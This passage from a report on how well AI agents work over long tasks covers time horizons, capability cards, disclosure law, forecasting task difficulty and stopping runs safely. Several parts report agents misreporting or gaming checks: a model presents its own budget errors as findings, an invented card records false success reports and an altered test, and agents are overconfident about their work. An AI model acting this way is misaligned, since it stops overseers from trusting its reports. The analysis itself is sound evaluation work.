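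Impossible requests lower the workplace rates too. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a file it can't open, or to reproduce a result that was wrong. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If one request in ten at OpenAI were impossible, agents would have succeeded on 51% of the possible tasks in the shorter band and 39% in the longer one. Refitting the curve on that assumption gives an 80% horizon of 26 minutes for possible tasks, but 10 minutes across all requests. If one request in five were impossible, no task length would reach 80%, however good the agent was.

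In the same example, requests that nobody could have fulfilled shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.6 but the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 1.4. Naam's choice of 80% therefore makes the comparison especially sensitive to such requests. A company setting a limit for unsupervised work still has good reason to look at 80% or higher, but it should first find out how many of its failed jobs were possible.

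People's choices about what to delegate could raise or lower the workplace success rates. Researchers may keep difficult work for themselves, which raises the agents' success rate, or they may try agents on difficult work because they lose little if the attempt fails, which lowers it. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned between March and October, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

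The same problem affects Naam's point about slow growth. Suppose an agent improves from 60% to 80% on easy tasks and from 20% to 40% on difficult ones. If its users respond by moving from three-quarters easy tasks to three-quarters difficult ones, its overall success rate stays at 50%. Estimates of how long the tasks would take a human would show this shift only if the difficult tasks were also longer.

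The success rate also depends on whether help counts as failure. If agents complete 60 of 100 tasks but need help with 31 of them, the rate is 60% if help is allowed and 29% if it is not. METR gives its agents complete instructions and no help, but real requests often leave something out, and a competent employee would ask about it. Counting every clarifying question as a failure would hold the agent to a stricter standard than the employee. But if people have to correct the agent's mistakes, it was not ready to work alone.

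OpenAI used the looser standard when it announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days. Agents that complete 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help can fit that description because it includes human direction. The two statements support very different limits for the billing manager.

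Impossible requests and differences in whose hours are counted could together account for a factor of 13 to 47, a range that includes Naam's 33. Benchmarks may therefore measure ability reasonably well, but Naam is right that they are a bad source of limits for a particular company. A manager who read the 6.6 hours as the working time of the company's own engineers would expect the model to succeed on four tasks in five, when it might succeed on only one in three.

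### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, avoided some of these problems by testing models on its own staff's work and judging the results as it would judge an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, which covered five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Reviewers scored each result against a list of requirements. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

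The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Their work was much further from finished than that figure suggests, because models tend to miss the harder requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. Even a model that met each of 20 independent requirements with 97% probability would meet all 20 only 54% of the time.

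Models did better at well-defined work such as programming and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. The same mistake in a company's scaffold would also invalidate a limit. If 22% of runs stopped early at every task length, an otherwise perfect agent would succeed only 78% of the time and would have no 80% horizon.

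The trial also included one case of successful transfer. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two have nearly the same ECI score. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people, so a company can't rely on a model to judge whether its own work meets the standard.

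Epoch is one small research organisation, and its tasks need more judgement than many office jobs. The trial is still a good model for a company that wants to test whether a limit holds in its own workplace, because the tasks and the acceptance standard are the company's own. The company also only has to judge whether it would accept the work, which is simpler than deciding whose hours to count.

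### What carries over to a new setting

Rankings transfer when one model is much better than another. Newer models beat much older ones in nearly every field, and all three recent models on the Remote Labor Index did better than every model tested before them. Rankings among the leading models are much less dependable. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared models on versions of the ECI for separate fields:

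| Model | Overall score | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

A customer who chose the overall leader for a database migration would have chosen the weaker of the two at software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal on 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did poorly at software engineering. The 17-point gap at Epoch and the reshuffled GDPval scores support the same conclusion. A benchmark can help the billing manager draw up a shortlist, but choosing between two strong agents requires a trial on the company's own jobs.

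Trends transfer better than limits, though only roughly. METR (2026) calculated the same doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 on its original suite and on version 1.1, which also used new testing software. Some of that agreement is automatic, because METR did not retest the oldest models and used their original horizons in both calculations. OpenAI's workplace figures are more independent. Their fitted 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's latest tests. Over a year, the horizon would grow 5-fold at the first rate and 10-fold at the second. OpenAI's fitted 80% horizon rose only slightly, so there is little sign that the trend transfers for 80% horizons.

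In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on three benchmarks of professional work to go along with real usefulness. However, they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that an agent can take over a whole job.

Absolute limits transfer worst, and dividing every published limit by 33 would not fix them, because the right divisor depends on the type of work, the tools, the staff and the definition of success. The billing manager could instead start from the published limit and run the agent on past migrations whose correct results the company already has. If the agent completes 14 different migrations of the intended length without a failure, the manager can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 80%, provided the agent uses the company's own scaffold and the usual reviewers accept the work.

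If the agent fails too many of these trials, giving it shorter jobs may not help much. Based on the slope fitted to OpenAI's October success rates, an agent that succeeds on a third of jobs would need jobs about 1/24 as long to reach 80%. Agents at OpenAI succeeded 25% of the time on one type of work and 79% on another. The manager may therefore gain more by giving the agent different types of work, or by letting it use a command line instead of the old system's screens.

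## What developers publish and what a capability card would contain

The billing manager's trial starts from a limit that someone has to publish. Developers already publish a great deal. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns 28 developers' reports into trading cards, lists OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, about two hours of reading. A capability card would be a short standard document, like the few pages in which a pilot can find an airliner's limits. It would cover what a model can do, how evaluators measured it and where the limits lie.

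### From model cards to agent cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. Their abstract, which Workroom Productions reproduces, describes a short document that gives a model's intended uses and its test results under various conditions. They wanted to discourage people from using models in unsuitable settings. Their worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. Each does one thing, so a page of error rates for different groups describes it fairly well.

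*AI System Disclosures*, from the US agency NTIA, divides the uses on a model card into those the developer intends (on-label) and those it doesn't intend but can predict (off-label). These labels could easily cover task length too, with a four-hour migration listed as on-label, for example, and a 40-hour one as off-label.

Documentation for general-purpose models no longer fits on a single page. Developers now publish system cards, which are long reports on the tests they ran before a release, and sometimes split the material across several documents. Saman Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* traces Google's case for the safety of Gemini 3 Pro through a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods.

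"Agent card" has two meanings. The first AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 67 systems, gave each a preliminary agent card. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems* says each card covers the system, its underlying model, notable safety evaluations and whether it works with other systems. In Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced in 2025, an agent card is a file that lists an agent's skills and address so other agents can call it. Neither kind has a field for how long a task may be.

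### What the newest documents offer a user

Before delegating an eight-hour job to a model, a manager needs to know how long or complex a task it can complete, at what success rate and under what conditions. Developers tend to describe ordinary use by kind of work instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 opens with advances in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions gains in "long-horizon knowledge work", a phrase that doesn't specify a length in hours.

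Google's model cards have a standard heading for known limitations, but sometimes contain little under it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says model cards provide essential information, including known limitations. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* recommends its model for "agentic performance" and "advanced coding", but for known limitations it only refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. A July 2026 card for a robotics model (Google DeepMind, 2026) similarly refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card. The *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card*, however, has its own entry, which mentions hallucinations (invented content), slowness and timeouts. A reference to another card can cover weaknesses that two models share, but it can't give a task-length limit for the new model.

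OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games. The test measures efficiency relative to people, but a customer could easily mistake the score for a reliability figure. Free Systems notes that the same model leaves substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. The model's score on the main index in *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, from the independent testing company Vals AI, was 63% on 6 October 2026.

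Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to it that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning was about alignment tests, but it also applies to a model with no observed failures on database migrations.

Some conditions of use affect a limit. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that safeguards automatically send many flagged queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. If the billing job includes rewriting the login system, a weaker model might do part of it. A limit that Anthropic measured without those safeguards might be too long.

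### Long tasks as evidence of danger

When developers and evaluators measure performance on long tasks, they are often trying to find out whether a model is dangerous. The AI Agent Index's card for one Google agent lists RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, under autonomy, and gives as the result Google's conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not crossed the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR includes RE-Bench problems in its time-horizon suite, and in 2025 it used GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes as evidence that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon puts its findings on automated AI research in the chapter on loss of control.

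A safety assessor and a customer should use opposite ends of the same interval. On METR's original suite, the 95% interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon ran from 68 to 281 minutes. An assessor who wants to know whether GPT-5 could do dangerous work alone should plan for 281 minutes. The billing manager should start from 68 minutes and go lower to get an acceptable success rate. The assessor should also test with the strongest scaffold available, because an attacker might use it, while the manager needs results from the scaffold the company will run.

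A developer could therefore publish an excellent assessment of a model's dangers that doesn't help users choose tasks for it. A test of database migrations, in turn, would be little help in judging whether the model could escape human control.

### What audits of disclosure find

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training data, test results and rules for use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

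The fall is partly due to a harder test, with 55 new indicators and stricter versions of several old ones. Companies also cooperated less, and only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored zero for basic information about the model itself.

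Four indicators concern capabilities. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose test results but often leave out details outsiders would need to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Without this information, a buyer can't tell whether a model succeeded on a four-hour task by working it out or by reproducing an answer from its training data.

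None of the 100 indicators covers how long a task can be before the model becomes unreliable, so a company could score 100 without giving the billing manager a limit on task length.

Documentation of agents has larger gaps, especially on safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, with 45 fields for each, based on public information and correspondence with developers. It has no information for 17% of all fields (227 of 1,350) and 56% of the 240 fields about safety. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The others might have safety tests only of the underlying model.

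An empty field doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests, because companies may keep results private. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries. About a quarter responded, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an operating envelope, though only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider of such a system must supply instructions for use that state its intended purpose, the accuracy the provider has tested and users can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. The instructions must also describe human oversight, the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs.

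Success rate would be a sensible measure of an agent's accuracy, and task length is clearly a foreseeable circumstance that affects it. But the Act leaves the choice of measure open, so a provider might report average accuracy on a set of ten-minute tasks and add a general remark that long tasks are harder.

The high-risk class includes listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, and safety components of certain products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the billing agent probably would not, even if its mistakes overcharged thousands of customers.

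The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. If the postponement took effect, a provider may not yet owe these instructions in December 2026, so a customer cannot assume that they are due.

Duties for general-purpose models took effect earlier, in August 2025. Developers of new models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build products on the models. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, and most free, open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties.

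The information must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. It must include the tasks the developer intends, the kinds of product the model can go into, the acceptable uses and the maximum size of inputs and outputs. A voluntary code of practice turns this list into a standard form. The only length limit listed is therefore on the text the model can take in and produce. An agent can fit all of a billing database's documentation into its context window and still fail to migrate the database.

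Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on transparency than those that hadn't, mostly because they published more about how people may use their models. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a model's intended uses and general restrictions on use, but not its success rate for those uses.

### A worked capability card

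The card below is for Exemplar Coder, a coding agent that does not exist. Every entry is invented.

| Field | Entry for Exemplar Coder (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | Version 3.2, build of 1 September 2026; scaffold 1.8; command line only; no fallback to another model |
| Task family | Moving billing records between relational databases under written conversion rules |
| Length limit | 4 hours of work for a contract database engineer new to the project |
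| Success rate near the limit | 292 of 300 migrations (97%); lower bound 95% |
| Complexity limits | At most 40 tables; an automatic test for every rule; work on a copy of the database |
| Conduct record | Violations in 5 of 300 runs: 2 false reports of success, 1 altered test, 2 cases of reading unrelated tables |
| Settings tested | 240 generated databases (236 successes); 60 past migrations from four customers (56 successes) |
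| Testers | The developer; an outside evaluator ran the customers' migrations |
| Known failures | Refunds that involve two currencies: failed 3 of 5 migrations |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or any earlier change of model, scaffold or tools |

A capability card would need to identify the model and scaffold by more than a version number. EvalEval, which collects evaluation results, asks developers to disclose the scaffold version, reasoning budget, context handling and number of attempts. The transparency index also has an indicator for quantization, which means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save money. If customers get a more heavily quantized model than the one the developer tested, the card describes a slightly different product from the one they are using.

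**Task family.** The narrow wording makes 300 migrations a reasonable sample, and it keeps out the job of reconstructing refund rules from old emails.

The length limit entry specifies whose hours it counts, because the customer's own engineer would probably be faster. All 300 migrations were rated at three to four hours. If the developer had included ten-minute jobs, the success rate would be higher but less informative about jobs near the limit.

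**Success rate.** With eight failures in 300 migrations, the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate for this mix of databases is at least 95%. The customers' migrations succeeded less often, 56 times out of 60 (93%), and because that sample is smaller, the developer can be equally confident only that the true rate is at least 85%. A buyer with an old, untidy database should plan for 85%. If the card left out the separate result for customers' migrations, that buyer might plan for 95% instead.

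**Complexity limits.** The manager can check each limit before the work starts. It takes a minute to count the tables and another to find out whether every conversion rule has a test. A limit such as "moderately complex databases only" would be much less useful, because the developer and the manager could disagree about whether a job qualified.

**Conduct record.** Exemplar Coder reported five of its eight failures. In the other three, it falsely reported success or altered a test, so a company without its own tests would have accepted the work. Three misleading runs out of 300 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%. The two runs that read unrelated tables produced correct migrations, so they count as violations but not as failures.

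**Settings and testers.** The evaluator's identity affects how much weight the results deserve. *Audit Cards* (2025), based partly on a review of 24 evaluation reports, proposes disclosing who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work. In the invented card, the outside testers found a lower success rate than the developer did. They may have graded more strictly, or the customers' databases may have been harder.

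**Known failures.** Engineers can often treat the failure of a hardware part as a random event with a known rate. Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a particular cause and recur until someone changes the design. This is a good reason for a card to list known failures and not just a success rate. If the card lists refunds in two currencies as a known failure, a company that gives them every day should do them by hand, and a company that never gives them can ignore the entry.

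Without the five two-currency migrations, the agent succeeded on 290 of 295, or 98.3%. The developer shouldn't publish that as the new success rate, because it decided to exclude those migrations after seeing the failures. It would have to confirm the figure on new migrations.

An **expiry date** forces someone to check whether the card still describes the product. By early November 2026, Google DeepMind's list of its cards, *Model cards*, had 16 Gemini entries dated that year. A developer that releases models this often would need to automate most of its testing. An expiry date also guards against outdated test sets, since customers' databases change even when the model doesn't.

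### Flattering tasks

Developers profit when customers delegate more work, so they have a reason to overstate a model's limit. They can do this without falsifying anything, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 80%, and its developer prepares ten different sets of 20 tasks, all equally representative. The agent has about an even chance of succeeding on 19 or more tasks in at least one set. The developer could then publish only that set and report a success rate of 95% or more.

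A more selective developer could build a task family from tasks its model does well. Training a model on similar tasks has much the same effect, which is one explanation for the large drops on Mercor's private tasks.

Publishing the task-selection rule before testing would prevent the trick with ten sets. An outside evaluator could also draw the tasks from customers' past jobs and keep them private. Vals AI, for example, runs all its own evaluations and creates many of its benchmarks. But outside evaluators need access and money, and one that depends on the developer for both may hesitate to publish bad results.

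Legal risk and weak market incentives can discourage developers from publishing limits. Customers can hold a developer to a stated limit, so a cautious legal department may prefer no limit to an ambitious one. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid very low transparency scores but have little reason to earn high ones. The three top scorers mostly sell to businesses, so corporate buyers who refuse to sign contracts without a capability card might do more to get limits published than a public ranking does.

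A developer that advertises a long task limit to customers will find it harder to argue to safety regulators that the same model can't work alone for long. Using one set of results for both purposes would discourage developers from overstating or understating the limit, provided customers get the lower end of the interval and regulators get the upper end.

### When a number loses its conditions

A short card makes it easy to quote the task length and leave out the rest, as has already happened with time horizons. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) takes Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of about 12 hours, estimates that open models trail by a factor of 1.74 in task length, and concludes that "under eight hours either model does the job".

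The horizon doesn't support Mozilla's advice, which would lead a reader to expect finished work and often not get it. On the shallow curve from the section on success rates, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 56% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a horizon shorter by a factor of 1.74 succeeds on 48%. Even on one-hour tasks, the rates are only about 82% and 76%.

Mozilla's mistake is a reason to print a limit at a useful success rate. If the only length on the card is one at which the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, quoting it without its conditions does less harm. A published card should also put the length and the rate in the same row, as in "4 hours at 95%". The invented card uses separate rows only to explain them.

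*AI Model Facts*, from the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, proposes a short label as an alternative to heavier disclosure rules. A short label suits facts that hold everywhere, such as a release date, but a task-length limit holds only under certain conditions. A label with room for the limit but not for the scaffold and task family it applies to would be worse than no label.

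### Cards written by deployers

A company that uses an agent has a strong reason to write its own card, because it knows its work far better than the developer does. It knows which customers have two currencies, which tables haven't been cleaned in years, and what its accountants will accept. Sidhpurwala, a security engineer at Red Hat, has proposed cards that cover a whole AI system instead of the model alone, and the company using the agent is often the only party that can see the whole system.

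The billing company could copy the developer's fields and fill them in with its own scaffold, databases and acceptance rules. It also has less reason than the developer to overstate the agent's reliability, because it bears the consequences when the agent fails.

Its weakness is sample size. Suppose the company runs Exemplar Coder on 20 past migrations and 19 succeed. The lower bound on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is only 78%. If the company's databases resemble those of the four customers on the developer's card, it can add their 56 successes in 60, for a total of 75 in 80 and a lower bound of 87%. The developer's card is therefore still useful to a deployer who knows the job better than the developer does, as long as the card gives counts as well as percentages.

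Deployers could pool their results in the same way. Twenty companies with 20 migrations each would have 400, more than the developer tested, on databases the developer didn't choose. They would have to agree on what counts as success and use the same model and scaffold, or record the differences. Companies may not report embarrassing failures, which would raise the pooled success rate just as it would if a developer chose tasks that its model does well on. An evaluator could reduce this bias by having companies register each trial before they run it.

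## Applying a documented limit in deployment

To apply a written limit, someone has to be able to tell whether a new job falls inside it. The invented card for Exemplar Coder allows migrations of up to four hours, but nobody has timed a person migrating the billing manager's database. The manager can ask an engineer for an estimate, look at how AI models have done on similar tasks, or ask the agent how likely it is to succeed.

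### Human estimates

Guessing a task's length is quick, but only about 80% of METR's guesses were within a factor of 4 of the true length. If the other 20% are split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, about one job in ten takes more than four times as long as estimated. A manager who wants to be 90% sure that a job takes under four hours would then need to accept only jobs estimated at one hour or less.

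That rule would turn away most of the work the card allows, so a better estimate is worth some effort. An engineer who has done similar migrations should guess more accurately, and the company's records of past jobs may be better still. The manager can also ask for the longest plausible time and compare that with the limit. The estimate has to be in the card's unit, a contract engineer's hours.

### Working backwards from models' results

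Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate human working time without timing anyone on the new tasks. They start from a record of which models completed which tasks and fit this equation to it:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

- P is the probability that a model completes a task.
- θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the task's difficulty.
- a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones.
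- σ is the same logistic function as in METR's success curve.

The difficulty b has no natural unit. To convert it into time, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line relating b to the logarithm of human time on METR's original 170 tasks. The line explained 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. For any other task, they estimate b from the models' results and use the line to convert it into human time.

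In a test on Cybench, a set of security puzzles with recorded human solving times, the method's estimate was between half and twice the recorded time for 92.3% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which estimated the times from task descriptions, put the tasks in roughly the right order, but their estimates were consistently too high. The method can't reliably estimate the difficulty of puzzles that no model has solved, so the test left them out, even though they are the tasks that are most important to exclude from an envelope.

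BRIDGE also can't estimate a task's length until models have attempted it. A manager who already has the agent's result on a migration has little use for the estimate, so the method suits a developer labelling a test suite better than a company screening a new job. It could still help with recurring work. If several models do as badly on one type of three-hour migration as they do on ten-hour tasks, the company should treat that type as a ten-hour job.

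### Predicting difficulty from the description

Ideally, a company would predict a job's difficulty before any model attempts it. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) tested this on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. It compared the predicted order of difficulty with the actual order, using a correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The best predictor reached 0.40 when it had trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 on benchmarks it had never seen, which are more like a company's first jobs.

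Results for programming tasks look better. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit, 2026) predicts an agent's chance of success from features such as the problem statement, the code and the tests. Its method has an AUROC of 0.84 on one benchmark. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But a predictor can score well above 0.5 using only how strong each agent is. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, a predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still had an AUROC of 0.72.

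Some predictors also use information that a manager doesn't have. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) finds that fixed features of a task predict success, but one of its three groups of features describes the correct solution, so nobody can measure those features before the work is done.

Difficulty also depends on the agent. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on individual tasks correlated at only 0.42. Their scores differed by at least 40 percentage points on 14 tasks, with Opus scoring higher on eight of them and Astra on six. A single difficulty rating could therefore wrongly place a job within or beyond the limit for the agent the company uses.

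### Asking the agent for a forecast

Agents can estimate their own chance of success, but their estimates tend to be far too high. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance.

In one experiment, models were offered nine programming contracts in sequence and chose whether to accept each one. Success earned $1, failure cost $1, and each model had an even chance of being able to do each task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, declined about half the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' choices made sense given their forecasts of their own success, but those forecasts were too high.

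Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for forecasts on 100 longer programming tasks. A separate agent built on the same model made each forecast, either before the work started or after seeing the result:

| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
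| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work did not help the agents spot failures, perhaps because wrong solutions often look plausible. Asking them to look for bugs instead of judging correctness reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success rates from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5.

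A company can use its own records to correct simple overconfidence. If jobs with an 80% forecast have succeeded 35% of the time, it can treat an 80% forecast as 35%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, such a statistical correction reduced the gap between forecasts and results to 0.01. But the correction doesn't improve how well the forecasts rank jobs. With an AUROC of 0.62 and normally distributed forecasts, accepting only the half of jobs with the higher forecasts would raise the success rate from 35% to about 43%.

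Training can help more. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for accurate forecasts of its own results in simulated household tasks. Training cut the gap between its forecasts and its results from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. The model became better at recognising tasks it would fail, but it still had trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one. Until the developer has tested a model's forecasts on the relevant kind of work, a low forecast is a good reason to add a review, but a high one does little to justify exceeding the limit.

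### Checking the other conditions

A job must also meet conditions other than length. Driving researchers have tried to automate a similar check of whether camera images fall inside a car's operational design domain (ODD). In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum turned a written ODD into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the road ahead is an intersection, and had AI models answer them for each image. An image counts as inside the ODD only if it passes all 11 questions.

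Small errors add up under this rule. A checker that is 94.2% accurate on each question, with independent errors, gets all 11 right only about half the time. One model had that accuracy on individual questions, and only 56% of the images it placed inside the ODD belonged there. GPT-4V did best, at 73.9%. Newer models would probably do better, but their errors would still add up in the same way.

Much of the difficulty came from the written limits. One company excludes "rain" and another "heavy rain", and several exclude "sharp" curves without giving an angle. The researchers had to agree on extra rules before they could label the images consistently. They chose images on which versions of the driving software agreed or disagreed strongly, and more than 40% of those from the developer's own datasets fell outside its ODD. Other images, such as one of a hiking trail, were technically inside it,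 although the developer clearly hadn't meant to include them.

The billing card avoids most of these problems because ordinary software can check its conditions, including whether the agent is connected to a copy of the database. An AI model only has to judge what a program can't, such as whether two written rules contradict each other.

### Noticing trouble during a run

Once a job starts, the scaffold could watch for signs that the run will fail. Published predictors of failure often have AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, but *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found that they mostly recognise hard tasks rather than failing runs.

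In one example, an agent solves one programming task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these two success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within each task, its AUROC is 0.50 because it gives every run the same forecast. In comparisons between runs of the same task by the same model, real predictors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 early in the run. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

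*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in 147,002 programming runs. After 20,000 tokens, the monitors could not distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. In 216 of 224 settings, letting the agent continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting it. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, but by about the same amount in successful and failed runs.

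This is a good reason to screen jobs before they start, and not to stop a run merely because it looks unpromising. A definite event is a better trigger:

| Trigger | Example in the billing migration | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Budget used up | 150 tool calls, when successful runs need about 60 | Pause and ask a person |
| Repetition | The same conversion fails three times with the same error | Pause and have a person check the plan |
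| Lapsed condition | A table turns out to contain two currencies | Leave that table for a person |
| Forbidden action | The agent tries to open the live database | Block the action and review the run |
| Failed check | The old and new invoice totals differ | Return to the last correct checkpoint |

A developer can set the budget from successful test runs. If 99% of them finished within 150 tool calls, a cap of 150 would cut off about one success in a hundred. A task that reaches the limit can go to a person or to another model. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) describes a system that passes a task from a small model to a larger one when time runs out.

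The scaffold has to enforce a time limit, because an instruction to the agent may not work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, but Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. Asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long. Finishing on time also doesn't prove that Astra was working throughout, since in 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, it went to sleep after apparently finishing the task.

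Agents' own time estimates are a poor basis for a budget. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated how long tasks would take by a factor of 4 to 7. On multi-step tasks, their estimates were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10.

Repetition is easy to detect but harder to fix, because in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* the agents usually kept the false belief that had caused it. If an agent gets stuck in a loop a second time, the task should therefore go to a person, along with the evidence the agent has seen.

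### Stopping safely halfway through a job

A driverless car can park on the shoulder, but an agent that simply stops may leave half the invoices in one format and half in another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats safe termination as a separate outcome from completion, in which the agent declines to go on or passes the job to someone else in a way the task allows. For the billing agent, a safe stop would take several steps:

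1. The scaffold blocks new actions and holds any messages the agent has not yet sent.
2. It checks whether the last action took effect.
3. It restores the database copy to the last correct checkpoint, or leaves it untouched for inspection.
4. It lists what the agent finished, what it did not start, and what remains uncertain.
5. A named person takes over and decides whether to resume.

The second step is necessary because a missing confirmation doesn't mean that an action failed. A payment system may process a refund and lose the connection before confirming it. If the agent tries again, the customer gets two refunds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a 2026 benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

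Engineers usually prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. In another benchmark cited in the same study, adding a key to every change reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. An agent may word its second request differently, so a key based on the wording would not match. The scaffold should base the key on fixed details, such as the invoice number and refund type.

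Files and messages need different precautions. The company can have the agent edit a copy of its files and replace the originals only after every test passes, so an interrupted run leaves the originals unchanged. The company can't unsend emails, so if the agent stops after sending 200 of 500 corrected invoices, the company has to finish the job or write to the 200 customers again. It can avoid this problem by holding all 500 in an outbox until the migration passes its checks.

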